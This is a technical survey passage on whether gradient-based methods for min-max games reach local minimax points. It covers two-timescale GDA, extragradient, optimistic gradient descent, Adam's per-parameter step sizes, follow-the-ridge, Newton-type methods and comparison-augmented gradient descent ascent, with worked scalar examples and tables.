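Every calm local minimax point, where the maximizer's response need only be proportional to the minimizer's move, satisfies this condition. When f_yy is invertible, the condition reduces to the usual one. In −x² + xy, every move in x tilts f along the flat direction y, so there is no direction left to test and the origin passes. The condition is not sufficient, since the origin of x²/2 + xy + y⁴ also passes but is not a local minimax point.

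Chae and colleagues prove that for large γ, H has fast and slow eigenvalues, much as at strict points. But only the nonzero eigenvalues of f_yy give fast ones, and the restricted Schur complement replaces the ordinary one. Flat directions of y add a third group, the rotating eigenvalues, which lie close to ±iσ√(α1 α2), where σ measures how strongly x interacts with a flat direction. Any remaining eigenvalues are exactly zero.

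The refined condition controls the signs of the real parts of the fast and slow eigenvalues, but not of the rotating group, whose real parts are much smaller than its imaginary parts. It therefore does not guarantee that GDA is stable in the rotating directions. Chae and colleagues prove that, for large γ, two-timescale GDA almost surely avoids every non-strict local minimax point at which the inward pull on some rotating pair is too weak. The origin is such a point for both xy and −x² + xy.

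EG can be stable despite some outward push on the rotating pairs. Chae and colleagues define s₀ as the largest outward push relative to the square of the rotation. For the game ax²/2 + cxy, s₀ = −a/(2c²). Let L be a bound on the norm of the Hessian of f. Their main theorem assumes that the full Hessian is invertible at a stationary point, and that either f_yy or the restricted Schur complement is too. The point then satisfies the refined condition and has s₀ < 1/(2L) if and only if, for some η* < 1/L, EG is stable there at every η between η* and 1/L once γ is large enough.

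So the maximizer's step has both a lower and an upper limit. For large γ, the lower limit is 2s₀. For ax²/2 + cxy, this is the threshold −a/c² found above. The next table compares the lower limit with 1/L.

| f(x, y) | EG needs α2 above | 1/L | Does the theorem cover the origin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 0 | 1 | yes |
| −x² + 4xy | 0.125 | 0.195 | yes |
| −x² + 2xy | 0.5 | 0.309 | no |
| −x² + xy | 2 | 0.414 | no |

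In games of this form with a < 0, the theorem applies only if |c| > √2|a|. It excludes −x² + xy, even though EG converges there at α2 = 3, because the limit of 1/L is needed for curvature in y, which this game lacks. The game with the added term −y₂² has such curvature, and the two limits do conflict there.

Chae and colleagues also show that EG avoids clearly wrong points. If η is below about 0.618/L and γ is large enough, EG from a random start has probability zero of converging to a given stationary point that violates the refined condition. The result requires either f_yy or the restricted Schur complement to be invertible at that point, but the full Hessian need not be.

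### A longer look-ahead for the maximizer

Kim and Kim (2024), in *Double-Step Alternating Extragradient with Increasing Timescale Separation for Finding Local Minimax Points*, removed the lower limit on the maximizer's step. They began by subtracting a small multiple of |y|² from f to give the maximizer some downward curvature. A multiple of order 1/√γ pulls the rotating eigenvalues inward strongly enough, but one of order 1/γ is too weak. The added term also moves the stationary points, so the method no longer solves the original problem.

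Alternating updates can supply the curvature without moving anything. Suppose the maximizer computes its gradient not at x but at x − ρ f_x(x, y), the point that the minimizer would reach with a step of length ρ. Near a stationary point, the maximizer then behaves as if f_yy were

f_yy − ρ f_yx f_xy.

The subtracted matrix is never negative, so it adds downward curvature wherever x interacts with y. At a stationary point f_x is zero and the look-ahead has no effect, so the stationary points stay the same. In ordinary alternation ρ = α1 = η/γ, which is too short to affect the rotating eigenvalues. Kim and Kim use ρ = η/√γ instead. This equals √(α1 α2), the geometric mean of the two players' step sizes. Each iteration of their method is EG with this look-ahead in both halves:

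x_trial = x − α1 f_x(x, y)

y_trial = y + α2 f_y(x − ρ f_x(x, y), y)

x_new = x − α1 f_x(x_trial, y_trial)

y_new = y + α2 f_y(x_trial − ρ f_x(x_trial, y_trial), y_trial)

It needs four partial gradients per iteration, as EG does, but at four different points instead of two.

On −x² + xy, the look-ahead gives the maximizer a curvature of −ρ. This produces an inward pull of order 1/√γ, while the outward push from −x² is of order 1/γ. The two no longer shrink at the same rate as γ grows, so the pull is stronger when the ratio γ is large enough. With α2 = 0.4, the method converges once γ exceeds about 16. At γ = 100, each step multiplies the squared distance to the origin by 0.990 in the long run, whereas standard EG with the same step sizes multiplies it by 1.006.

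Kim and Kim's theorem makes the same invertibility assumptions as Chae and colleagues' theorem but needs no condition on s₀. For any η below 1/L, a stationary point satisfies the refined condition if and only if their method is stable there for all sufficiently large γ. Their L is slightly larger because it combines separate bounds for the two players' gradients. For −x² + x y₁ − y₂², L equals 3, so their method works for any α2 below 1/3 with a large enough ratio, although EG and OGD fail there at every step size. As with EG, a randomly started run almost surely avoids points that violate the refined condition, in this case for η below about 0.437/L.

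The required ratio between the step sizes grows as α2 shrinks. On −x² + xy it is roughly (2/α2 − 1)², which is 16 for α2 = 0.4 and about 2,400 for α2 = 0.04. The method therefore also eventually fails if both step sizes shrink at a fixed ratio.

As with GDA, the required ratio depends on second derivatives at the unknown solution. Kim and Kim therefore propose a version in which γ grows without bound during training, slightly more slowly than the square root of the number of steps, while α2 stays fixed. They prove that if f has continuous third derivatives, this version is stable at the same points even when the threshold is unknown. Convergence is slower than geometric because α1 keeps shrinking. They have no proof that this version avoids points that violate the refined condition, because the standard avoidance theorem assumes a fixed update rule.

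In tests on −x² + 2xy, where standard EG needs α2 > 0.5, GDA, EG and EG with ordinary alternation all failed to converge to the origin at a fixed ratio of 20. The method with the longer look-ahead converged at that ratio but failed at a ratio of 2. The version with a growing ratio converged.

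## Do separate step sizes for each parameter, as in Adam, change the answer?

Extragradient (EG) and optimistic gradient descent (OGD) fail on the game −x² + xy₁ − y₂² because the maximizer needs a long step in y₁ and a short one in y₂. A method with a separate step size for each parameter would avoid this conflict. Adam, the optimizer used in most GAN training, scales each parameter's step separately. Zhang and colleagues suggested that steps of this kind "might be necessary" in their study of local robust points, a wider class than the minimax points.

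### Local robust points

At a local robust point, both players guard against the opponent's response, whereas at a local minimax point only the minimizer does. As before, let g_ε(x) be the largest value of f(x, y) over all y within distance ε of y₀. Let l_ε(y) be the smallest value of f(x, y) over all x within distance ε of x₀. The point (x₀, y₀) is a local robust point if x₀ is a local minimum of g_ε and y₀ is a local maximum of l_ε, each for its own sequence of radii shrinking to zero. A radius may also equal zero, which means the player assumes the opponent will not move, so every local saddle, minimax and maximin point is also robust.

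In the scalar game f(x, y) = ax²/2 + cxy + by²/2 with c ≠ 0, the origin is robust exactly when c² ≥ ab. If c = 0, it is robust only when it is a saddle point. The new cases are therefore those with a < 0 < b, which the earlier classification listed as solutions of no kind. One of them is −x² + xy + y². Its two worst-case functions are

g_ε(x) = ε² + ε|x| − x² and l_ε(y) = −ε² − ε|y| + y²,

and near zero the terms in |x| and |y| dominate, so a cautious player stays put. A player who expects the opponent to stand still would leave, because f falls along x and rises along y. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a game with no leader and no follower. In the min-max problem, by contrast, the maximizer sees x and would never stay at a minimum in y.

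### Robust points that OGD reaches and EG cannot

Zhang and colleagues prove that in scalar games with c² ≠ ab, GDA (with or without momentum), EG and OGD converge only to robust points. At any other stationary point, H has at least one real positive eigenvalue, which prevents all of these methods from converging there. They also prove that OGD can reach every robust point of these games with suitable step sizes and k, but EG cannot.

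The difference comes from the direction in which λ lies in the complex plane. Multiplying both step sizes by the same factor multiplies λ by that factor, so λ slides along a ray from zero and keeps its angle θ to the positive real axis. With k just above 1, OGD is stable where |λ| < 1 and |λ − 1/2| > 1/2. On the ray, this means

cos θ < |λ| < 1,

so some factor works for every θ above zero. EG with very long trial steps needs Re(λ + λ²) < 0, which on the ray becomes

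cos θ + |λ| cos 2θ < 0.

If θ is 45° or less, the left side is positive for every |λ|, and no factor works.

The players can change θ only through the ratio γ. For OGD it is enough that the eigenvalues are not real, which happens when (a + γb)² < 4γc². If a and b are both nonzero, γ = |a/b| satisfies this inequality at every robust point with c ≠ 0 and c² ≠ ab. If only a is zero, a small enough γ satisfies it, and if only b is zero, a large enough γ does.

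EG runs into trouble at the origin of −x² + xy + y²/2, where a = −2, b = 1 and c = 1. The eigenvalues add up to 2α1 + α2 and multiply to 3α1α2. When they are complex,

cos θ = (2α1 + α2) / (2√(3α1α2)),

which is never below √(2/3), so θ is at most about 35°. When they are real, they are positive. EG therefore fails for every pair of step sizes and every trial length. OGD converges with, for example, α1 = 0.37, α2 = 0.74 and k = 1.05, though the error shrinks by only about 1.4% per step. The window is narrow, since at γ = 2 the value of α1 has to lie between 0.33 and 0.41.

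The same calculation shows that, for all games with a < 0 < b, EG can reach the origin if and only if c² > |ab|. This explains why EG with long trial steps converged earlier on −x² + 4xy + y², where c² = 16 and |ab| = 4.

### A conflict that no pair of step sizes resolves

With more variables, OGD loses this advantage. Zhang and colleagues prove it on

f = −x₁² + x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + y₂².

The part of the game in x₁ and y₁ is −x₁² + x₁y₁, whose origin is a local minimax point. The part in x₂ and y₂ is its mirror image, whose origin is a local maximin point. The origin of the combined game is neither, because the minimizer can lower the value by changing x₁ and the maximizer can raise it by changing y₂.

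With long trial steps, OGD needs 1/α1 > α2 > 1 on x₁ and y₁, and 1/α2 > α1 > 1 on x₂ and y₂. These conditions contradict each other, since the first requires α2 > 1 and the second requires α2 < 1. Shorter trial steps only make the conditions stricter. EG, GDA and momentum also fail, because one of the two games has real positive eigenvalues whatever the players' step sizes.

Separate step sizes remove the conflict. Suppose x₁ and y₂ take steps of 0.1, and y₁ and x₂ take steps of 2. Both games then have the eigenvalues 0.1 ± 0.44i, and OGD converges for any k between 1 and 1.8. At k = 1.5, the error shrinks by about 3% per step. In the slow variables, f curves the wrong way for the player controlling them (concave for the minimizer, convex for the maximizer), and the fast variables respond to the slow ones. Each player controls one slow and one fast variable, so a single step-size ratio between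 the players cannot work.

The example has a weakness as evidence about good solutions, since it depends on the shape of the neighborhood. If each coordinate may move by up to ε independently, then

g_ε(x) = ε² + ε|x₁| + ε|x₂| − x₁²,

and the origin is robust. If y must instead stay inside a disc of radius ε, the maximizer's best move at x = 0 spends the whole radius on y₂. Any response through y₁ then costs some of that gain. For x₂ = 0 and small nonzero x₁, the largest value is at most ε² − (3/4)x₁², so the minimizer profits by moving and the origin is not robust. Zhang and colleagues point out this sensitivity themselves, using the same function with the indices exchanged, and they choose neighborhoods aligned with the eigenvectors of f_xx and f_yy. Local minimax points do not have this problem.

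### The same conflict at a true minimax point

Their stability conditions also produce the conflict at a local minimax point. The following example is a derivation from those conditions, not one of their theorems. Take

f = −x₁² + x₁y₁ + x₂² − 50y₂².

For small x, the objective under the maximizer's best response is ε|x₁| − x₁² + x₂², which has a local minimum at zero, so the origin is a local minimax point. The game in x₁ and y₁ needs α2 > 1 even with the longest trial steps. But y₂ doesn't interact with any other variable, and its eigenvalue is −100α2. EG and OGD both require the modulus of this eigenvalue to be below 1, so α2 < 0.01. No α2 satisfies both conditions, and the two limits are a factor of 100 apart, compared with a factor of 2 in the game −x² + xy₁ − y₂².

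Separate step sizes solve the problem here too. With step sizes of 0.1 for x₁ and x₂, 2 for y₁ and 0.005 for y₂, OGD with k = 1.5 converges, and the error shrinks by about 3% per step.

This remedy works only because the flat and the curved directions of y happen to coincide with individual parameters. Suppose the same game uses the parameters u = (y₁ + y₂)/√2 and v = (y₁ − y₂)/√2 instead, with step sizes s_u and s_v. The part without x₂ becomes

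−x₁² + x₁(u + v)/√2 − 25(u − v)².

OGD at its most tolerant needs |λ| < 1 and Re(1/λ) < 1 for each of the three eigenvalues. The reciprocals 1/λ sum to 0.995(s_u + s_v)/(s_u s_v), which must be below 3, so s_u + s_v must exceed 1.3. The eigenvalues sum to 2α1 − 50(s_u + s_v), which must be above −3, so α1 must exceed 31. The products of pairs of eigenvalues sum to −99.5α1(s_u + s_v), which must be smaller than 3 in absolute value, but these bounds on α1 and s_u + s_v make it larger than 4,000. No positive step sizes therefore satisfy all the conditions.

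There is no particular reason to expect a neural network's parameters to line up with the directions of high and low curvature, so separate step sizes for each parameter are only a partial remedy, even if chosen perfectly.

### How Adam scales its steps

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, keeps two running averages for each parameter. If g is the parameter's current gradient, one step computes

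avg = m · avg + (1 − m) · g

sq = r · sq + (1 − r) · g²

change = h · avg / √(sq + δ²)

The minimizer subtracts the change and the maximizer adds it. The learning rate is h, the momentum is m, r controls how slowly old gradients fade from the average of squares, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Papers usually write β₁, β₂ and ε for m, r and δ, with common values 0.9, 0.999 and 10⁻⁸. Because both averages start at zero, Adam also divides avg by 1 − mᵗ and sq by 1 − rᵗ after t steps, a correction that fades quickly.

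Each parameter's effective step size is thus h/√(sq + δ²), which depends on the size of its recent gradients, not on its curvature, though the two are related. In the game −x₁² + x₁y₁ + x₂² − 50y₂², the gradients of y₁ and y₂ are x₁ and −100y₂. If x₁ and y₂ both equal 0.1, the gradient of y₂ is 100 times as large as that of y₁, and Adam makes the step size for y₂ smaller by about that factor, as the game requires. Once y₂ falls to 0.001 and x₁ is still 0.1, the two gradients have the same size, so Adam gives both parameters the same step size, although the curvatures have not changed.

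Zhang and colleagues proved that uniform step sizes fail at their robust point and explained why. They did not analyze separate step sizes for each parameter, and they mention Adam only in a closing remark, as an example of a method that uses them.

### Without noise, the separate scaling disappears

Near a stationary point, gradients are proportional to the distance from the point, so sq is proportional to the square of that distance. As training approaches the point, sq becomes negligible next to δ², and every parameter's effective step size tends to the same value, h/δ.

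Bock and Weiß (2021), in *Local Convergence of Adaptive Gradient Descent Optimizers*, made this precise for ordinary minimization with exact gradients. They treat avg, sq and the parameters as one state and compute the eigenvalues of its update at a minimum. The average of squares contributes only eigenvalues equal to r and does not affect the others. Adam converges at a geometric rate from nearby if

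(h/δ) (1 − m) μ < 2(1 + m),

where μ is the largest curvature at the minimum. They prove the result for two common ways of placing the constant, inside the square root and outside it. RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, loses its separate scaling in the same way. AdaGrad, which adds up squared gradients and never forgets them, can keep different step sizes at the end, but these reflect the route the run took. The method of Bock and Weiß gives no convergence result for AdaGrad.

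Their condition matters in practice because δ is very small. They ran Adam on x²/2 + 10 with h = 0.01 and m = 0.9, for which the condition requires δ above about 2.63 · 10⁻⁴. The run converged geometrically with δ = 10⁻², jumped around irregularly with δ slightly below the threshold, and oscillated around the minimum with δ = 10⁻⁸. Even when the condition holds, convergence is only local, since Adam has cycles of length two on simple quadratic functions for every choice of its settings.

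Feng, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, carried this kind of analysis over to two players who update simultaneously with the same learning rate and exact gradients. At a local saddle point, each eigenvalue λ of GDA's matrix H, computed with step size 1, gives two growth factors ρ for Adam:

ρ² − (1 + m + (1 − m)(h/δ)λ)ρ + m = 0.

This is the equation for GDA with heavy-ball momentum m and step size (1 − m)h/δ, so noise-free Adam reduces to that method close to the point. Its stable region is the ellipse found earlier for −x² + xy, which lies entirely to the left of the imaginary axis. The derivation assumes only that the gradients vanish at the point, so it also applies at stationary points that are not saddle points. With separate learning rates h₁ and h₂ and a common δ, the players' step-size ratio is γ = h₂/h₁.

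So noise-free Adam, with small enough h/δ, is geometrically stable at exactly the points where small-step GDA is stable at the same ratio. It therefore fails on the same earlier games as GDA, including −x² + xy. It also fails on both conflict examples above, because its step sizes for all of one player's parameters become equal.

Feng and colleagues state that Adam always diverges in bilinear games xᵀAy, whatever its parameters. An extragradient or optimistic version of Adam would tolerate rotation, but its step sizes would still become the same for every parameter, because its denominators would also tend to δ.

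### Momentum works in reverse

At local saddle points, the theorem of Feng and colleagues gives the exact limit on the learning rate. Writing R and I for the real and imaginary parts of λ, Adam converges locally if and only if, for every λ,

h/δ < 2(1 − m²)|R| / ((1 − m)²R² + (1 + m)²I²).

They assume that the interaction between the players is strong enough to give at least one eigenvalue an imaginary part larger than its real part. They also assume a condition that makes every real part negative, which holds for almost all interactions if there is any curvature. For I = 0, the formula reduces to the limit of Bock and Weiß.

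The next table compares the formula's values for the game x²/20 + xy − y²/20, where λ = −0.1 ± i, and for minimizing x²/2. It also lists the limit that follows from the differential equation Feng and colleagues use to approximate Adam.

| Momentum m | Game: exact limit on h/δ | Game: limit from the differential equation | Minimizing x²/2: limit on h/δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 38 |
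| 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 6 |
| 0 | 0.198 | 0.202 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.550 | 0.606 | 0.667 |
| −0.9 | 0.824 | 3.84 | 0.105 |

More momentum permits larger learning rates in minimization, but in the game it lowers the learning rate limit as m increases from about −0.82, where the limit peaks at 1. The differential equation agrees well for the usual positive values of m and badly for strongly negative ones.

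The usual settings are far from these limits. A learning rate of 2 · 10⁻⁴ with δ = 10⁻⁸ gives h/δ = 20,000. At that value, noise-free Adam would not converge even to the saddle point in the table, although ordinary GDA does for any step size below about 0.2. Feng and colleagues also find that a large δ helps local convergence, whereas the custom is to keep δ as small as possible.

### Adam away from the limit

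When δ is tiny, gradients stay much larger than δ throughout a run, so the run never enters the region that the local theorems describe. If the gradients also change slowly, avg/√sq is close to 1 or −1, so each parameter moves by about h per step in the direction given by its gradient's sign. Curvature then no longer limits the step size. In the conflict example with −50y₂², y₂ moves to within about h of zero and stays there.

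The rotation between the players remains, though. In an idealized model where the minimizer always moves at speed h₁ and the maximizer at speed h₂ = γh₁, one can follow the game −x² + xy by hand. If γ ≤ 2, y never catches up with 2x, the value at which the minimizer would turn around, and both variables run off. If γ > 2, the players circle the origin, and each half turn multiplies their distance from it by

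(γ + 2)/(γ − 2),

which is above 1 for every γ. For the strict minimax point of −(3/2)x² + 2xy − y²/2, the same model gives a threshold of γ = √3 instead of 3. Sign-like steps therefore lower the required ratio in this game, but equal learning rates still lead away from the solution.

These derivations are only a rough guide, because Adam's averages lag behind the gradients. Feng and colleagues compared the sign model with Adam on three test games. On two of them it diverged or approached a different equilibrium, while their finer differential equation stayed close to Adam. The finer equation contains a correction proportional to

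K = (1 + m)/(1 − m) − (1 + r)/(1 − r).

With m = 0.9 and r = 0.999, K is 19 − 1999 = −1980. On xy, the equation implies that |x| + |y| shrinks when K is negative and grows when K is positive, as long as gradients are well above δ. The shrinking comes from the lag of sq. When x and y are both positive, x moves toward zero and y moves away from it. The gradient with respect to x is y, which is growing, so sq underestimates it and x takes longer steps. The gradient with respect to y is x, which is shrinking, so sq overestimates it and y takes shorter steps. The lag of avg has the opposite effect.

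Close to the origin, the same equation gives an outward push, which agrees with the theorem on bilinear games. Together, the two results suggest that a run with a negative K ends up circling at some distance from the saddle point, so "diverges" in the theorem means that Adam does not settle, not that it escapes to infinity. In the GAN experiments of Feng and colleagues, smaller m and larger r went with smaller gradients, which also fits the role of K.

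### With noise, the scaling follows the noise

In practice, training computes gradients from small random batches of data. At a stationary point the average gradient is zero, but the gradients from individual batches are not, and sq settles near their variance σ². Each parameter's effective step size is then about h/√(σ² + δ²), so step sizes still differ between parameters at the end of training.

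Whether separate step sizes help depends on how the noise is distributed across the parameters. In the minimax game −x₁² + x₁y₁ + x₂² − 50y₂², the step for y₁ must be more than 100 times the step for y₂. When noise dominates δ, this requires the noise in y₂ to be more than 100 times as strong as the noise in y₁. If the two are equally noisy, no learning rate works, and if y₁ is noisier, Adam makes the conflict worse.

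The noise does roughly track curvature in one case, the original GAN objective at an ideal point, where the generator's samples have the same distribution as the real data and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. Let φ be the discriminator's output before its final sigmoid, and let φ′ be the derivative of φ with respect to one discriminator parameter. The objective's curvature in that parameter is −½E[φ′²]. The gradient from one real and one generated sample has variance ½Var(φ′), which is never larger than the size of the curvature. A discriminator parameter with no curvature therefore has no noise, and Adam would give it a very long step, as the maximizer needs in the game −x² + xy.

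This calculation supports Zhang and colleagues' idea about Adam, but it covers only individual parameters of one player at one idealized point. With simultaneous updates, Adam would need the look-ahead of EG or OGD as well as long steps to converge on −x² + xy. The theorems of Feng and colleagues do not settle the question, because they assume exact gradients and concern only local saddle points.

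## Can a method be made to converge only to local minimax points?

All the methods covered so far can converge to points that do not solve the min-max problem. More selective methods need more information than the gradients near the current point. Researchers have tried using second derivatives and comparing function values at points farther away.

### Follow-the-ridge

Where f curves downward in y, the points with f_y = 0 form a surface y = r(x), on which y is the maximizer's local best response to x. Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019), in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*, call this surface a ridge. Every strict local minimax point lies on one. If the players stand on the ridge, GDA moves x and leaves y where it is, so they step off it. Wang and colleagues add a term to the maximizer's update that prevents this:

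x_new = x − α1 f_x

y_new = y + α2 f_y + α1 (f_yy)^(-1) f_yx f_x

The step in x changes the maximizer's gradient f_y by about −α1 f_yx f_x. The added step in y changes it by f_yy times that step, or +α1 f_yx f_x, so the two changes cancel. Follow-the-ridge therefore moves parallel to the ridge while the ordinary term α2 f_y pulls y onto it.

In the game −(3/2)x² + 2xy − y²/2, the ridge is y = 2x. Let d = y − 2x be the distance from it. The minimizer's gradient is then x + 2d, and the update becomes

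d_new = (1 − α2) d

x_new = (1 − α1) x − 2α1 d

The distance d shrinks by the same fraction at every step, regardless of x, and once d is small, x shrinks too. Starting from (0.01, 0.01) with both step sizes equal to 0.1, x first rises to about 0.0125, then falls below 0.0007 by step 49. Under GDA with the same settings, x has passed 1 by then.

The same change of variables works in general. Each step multiplies displacements by the eigenvalues of I + α2 f_yy and I − α1 S, where S is the Schur complement. These eigenvalues are all real, so the players do not rotate around the solution. For small enough steps, the eigenvalues all have absolute value below 1 exactly when f_yy is negative definite and S is positive definite. Among stationary points where f_yy is invertible, follow-the-ridge is therefore geometrically stable at exactly the strict local minimax points, for any ratio γ = α2/α1.

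Wang and colleagues also prove that fixed positive definite scalings of the two gradients, such as a separate constant step size for each parameter, do not change this set of points. Because the eigenvalues are real, ordinary positive momentum speeds up convergence as it does in minimization. It lowers their bound on the number of steps from order κ² to order κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest relevant curvature.

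They compared six methods on three small functions. Two of these are the minimax and maximin games used throughout, multiplied by two. The third is

g(x, y) = (4x² − (y − 3x + x³/20)² − y⁴/10) · e^(−(x² + y²)/100),

whose second derivatives at the origin are f_xx = −10, f_xy = 6 and f_yy = −2, so that S = 8. Besides GDA, EG and OGD, they ran consensus optimization and symplectic gradient adjustment, two methods that use second derivatives to damp rotation.

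| Function | The origin | Methods that converged to the origin |
|---|---|---|
| −3x² + 4xy − y² | strict local minimax point | follow-the-ridge, consensus optimization, symplectic adjustment |
| 3x² + 4xy + y² | strict local maximin point | all except follow-the-ridge |
| g(x, y) | strict local minimax point | follow-the-ridge; the others settled into cycles |

These results match the theory, but they do not show that GDA must fail on the first and third functions. The origin attracts GDA on both if the steps are small and γ is large enough, above 3 for the first function and above 5 for g.

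The GAN experiments with follow-the-ridge were small. On a one-dimensional mixture of three Gaussians, using networks with two hidden layers and the original GAN objective, GDA and EG missed part of the distribution and never settled. Consensus optimization found all three peaks, but its gradients were still shrinking slowly after 50,000 iterations. Follow-the-ridge also found all three, and its gradients vanished. At its end point, the eigenvalues of f_yy were all zero or negative and those of S were all zero or positive, as a local minimax point requires. On images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1, follow-the-ridge's gradients fell much faster than GDA's but did not reach zero, and its samples did not look correspondingly better.

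The update needs f_yy to be invertible. To ensure this, Wang and colleagues added a small penalty on the discriminator's weights, which slightly changes the problem being solved. f_yy can also become singular before a run reaches the solution. This happens when the run passes from a region where f curves upward in some direction of y to one where it curves downward, and the correction term can become arbitrarily large near the crossing.

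For a large network, f_yy is too big to store or invert, so implementations compute the correction with conjugate gradients, an iterative solver that needs only products of f_yy with vectors. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Newton-type Methods for Minimax Optimization*, timed one pass over the same two digits. Follow-the-ridge took 6.2 seconds, and GDA with 20 ascent steps per descent step took 2.8.

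### Newton steps

A method that already solves a linear system in f_yy can use the solution to move y straight to its best response. Zhang, Wu and colleagues propose two methods that do this. GD-Newton takes a gradient step in x and then the Newton step y_new = y − (f_yy)^(-1) f_y. Complete Newton also replaces the gradient step in x with x_new = x − S^(-1) f_x.

Near a strict local minimax point, badly scaled curvature in y does not slow GD-Newton, and Complete Newton converges quadratically, with the number of correct digits roughly doubling every two steps. On −(3/2)x² + 2xy − y²/2, Complete Newton goes from (0.01, 0.01) to (0.02, 0.04) and then exactly to the origin. In GAN tests that started from the output of GDA, the gradients fell faster under both methods than under follow-the-ridge, with similar time per pass (4.5 and 7.0 seconds).

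The Newton methods are faster but less selective, because a Newton step moves toward stationary points of any kind. On the maximin game (3/2)x² + 2xy + y²/2, Complete Newton also reaches the origin in two steps. GD-Newton moves away from that point, but on x² + y² it converges to the origin, the worst point for the maximizer. Zhang, Wu and colleagues prove that the methods converge to strict local minimax points from nearby, but not that they avoid other stationary points. They recommend the methods for finishing a run that is already close to a solution.

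### The open problem

The follow-the-ridge update is undefined on −x² + xy, because f_yy = 0. In 2023, Chae and colleagues posed the general question as an open problem, asking whether any first-order method converges only to local minimax optima. A first-order method may use function values and gradients but not Hessians. In ordinary minimization, the answer is essentially yes, since gradient descent from a random start avoids stationary points where the loss curves downward in some direction.

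Where f_yy is invertible, two-timescale GDA already converged only to strict local minimax points, but the guarantee for two-timescale EG also allowed convergence to some points that are not local minimax. Chae and colleagues asked for either a new method or a better definition of the target to close this gap.

No condition on second derivatives can close it. Consider

f(x, y) = x²/2 + xy + p(y),

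where p and its first two derivatives are zero at y = 0. If p(y) = −y⁴, the origin is a local saddle point. If p(y) = y⁴, it is the wrong point from the earlier example, which attracts GDA at every ratio. All second derivatives at the origin are the same in both cases.

GDA, EG, OGD and their momentum versions compute a smooth function of gradients near the current point, so their growth factors at a stationary point depend only on the second derivatives there. If such a method is geometrically stable at the origin for p(y) = −y⁴, it is also geometrically stable there for p(y) = y⁴, even though the maximizer can then gain by moving. Adding third or fourth derivatives would not be enough either. For p(y) = e^(−1/y²), with p(0) = 0, every derivative at zero vanishes, yet the maximizer still gains by moving. To tell the cases apart, a method has to examine f at some distance from the point,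 and that distance must not shrink to zero as the method converges.

### Adding comparisons to gradient steps

In 2026, Hu and Simchi-Levi partly answered the open problem with comparison-augmented gradient descent ascent, which targets calm local minimax points where the full Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives in x and y together, is invertible. At a calm point, the maximizer can undo the minimizer's gain with a response proportional to the minimizer's move. The origin is calm for −x² + xy, where the response y = x is enough, but not for −x² + xy³, where the response must be at least |x|^(1/3) in size, which is much larger than |x| near zero.

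They prove that a stationary point (x₀, y₀) with an invertible full Hessian is a calm local minimax point if and only if it meets two conditions. First, y₀ must be a local maximum of f(x₀, y). Second, the restricted Schur complement, which is the curvature in x along moves that leave the flat directions of y untouched, must be positive definite. The origin of x²/2 + xy + y⁴ violates only the first condition. Their method enforces the first condition by comparing function values and the second by taking gradient steps.

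The gradient part has an extra variable v, of the same size as y, that slowly follows y:

x_new = x − (η/γ) f_x

y_new = y + η (f_y − s(y − v))

v_new = v + (ηs/γ)(y − v)

Here η = 1/(4L), where L bounds the size of the full Hessian everywhere, and s is the strength of the pull towards v. Because v moves slowly, the maximizer behaves for a while as if f had extra downward curvature s in every direction of y. When the variables stop moving, v equals y and the pull is zero, so the pull does not change the stationary points.

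A single number q between 0 and 1 sets the remaining parameters, with s = Lq and γ = 1/q². On −x² + xy, the pull towards v then damps the players at a rate proportional to q, while −x² pushes x outward at a rate proportional to q². The damping therefore dominates when q is small. The gradient part is unstable at q = 1/4 and stable at q = 1/8. The maximizer's step η can be short, so the method avoids the conflict that makes EG and OGD fail on −x² + xy₁ − y₂².

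Small values of q make the method slow. Each step moves v only about q³/4 of the remaining distance, so at q = 1/16 the error takes roughly 16,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e.

### The random comparison and its margin

After each gradient step, the method draws a random point y′ within distance ℓ = q of the new y and holds the new x fixed. It moves the maximizer to y′ only if

f(x, y′) > f(x, y) + ℓ √(Lℓ(|∇f| + s|y − v|)).

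The test needs two function values, and its right-hand side reuses the gradient the method has already computed. The last term is a margin that shrinks to zero as the run approaches a stationary point.

Suppose the run is at distance e from a true solution, and ℓ is small enough that no y within ℓ beats y₀. Then a random move can gain at most 2Lℓe. The margin is proportional to √e, so it exceeds this gain when e is small. The method therefore rejects every random move near the solution and converges as it would without the comparisons.

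At a point where y₀ is not a local maximum, some moves within distance ℓ increase the maximizer's objective by a fixed amount. The margin eventually falls below that amount, one of the random draws lands on such a move, and the maximizer jumps away. If y₀ is a local maximum but the restricted Schur complement has a negative direction, the gradient part has a growth factor above 1 for every s and γ, so the method has probability zero of converging there from a randomly perturbed start.

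### Restarts and the two theorems

A suitable q depends on the solution, which the method does not know, so it tries q = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each trial starts from a small random perturbation of the point where the last one stopped. The n-th step of a trial may be no longer than α²(1 − α)ⁿ, where α is at most 1/2 and is smaller when the gradient at the trial's starting point is smaller. The trial ends at the first step that exceeds this bound. The allowed step lengths add up to at most α, so a trial that never exceeds the bound must converge, and Hu and Simchi-Levi prove that it converges to a stationary point.

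The method restarts locally at most K times, and K is larger when the initial point is closer to stationary. For example, K is 10 if the initial gradient has norm 0.001L. After K failures, each new trial starts from a point drawn from a normal distribution around the original start, with a randomly chosen q.

Both theorems assume that f has continuous second derivatives and that L is known.

- **Local theorem.** Every calm local minimax point with an invertible full Hessian has a neighborhood from which the method either stops at that point or converges to it. Convergence is geometric after finitely many restarts and holds for every outcome of the random draws. Other stationary points may be of any kind.
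- **Global theorem.** If every stationary point has an invertible full Hessian, and at least one calm local minimax point exists, then from any non-stationary start the method converges to some calm local minimax point with probability 1.

The two parts of the global theorem have different value in practice. On every trial, the comparisons and growth factors prevent the method from settling at a wrong point. The guarantee that the method converges at all comes from random search. The normal distribution gives every region a positive probability, so a trial eventually starts close enough to a solution with a small enough q.

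That wait can be extremely long. If x, y and v have ten coordinates in total, a draw lands within 0.1 of its own center with probability about 3 · 10⁻¹⁴, and it is even less likely to land that close to a solution far from the center. Hu and Simchi-Levi give no bound on the number of steps.

The assumption about the Hessian also excludes many neural networks. If rescaling the weights leaves a network's output unchanged, its stationary points come in continuous families, and the Hessian is singular at those points.

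### Tests on two and four variables

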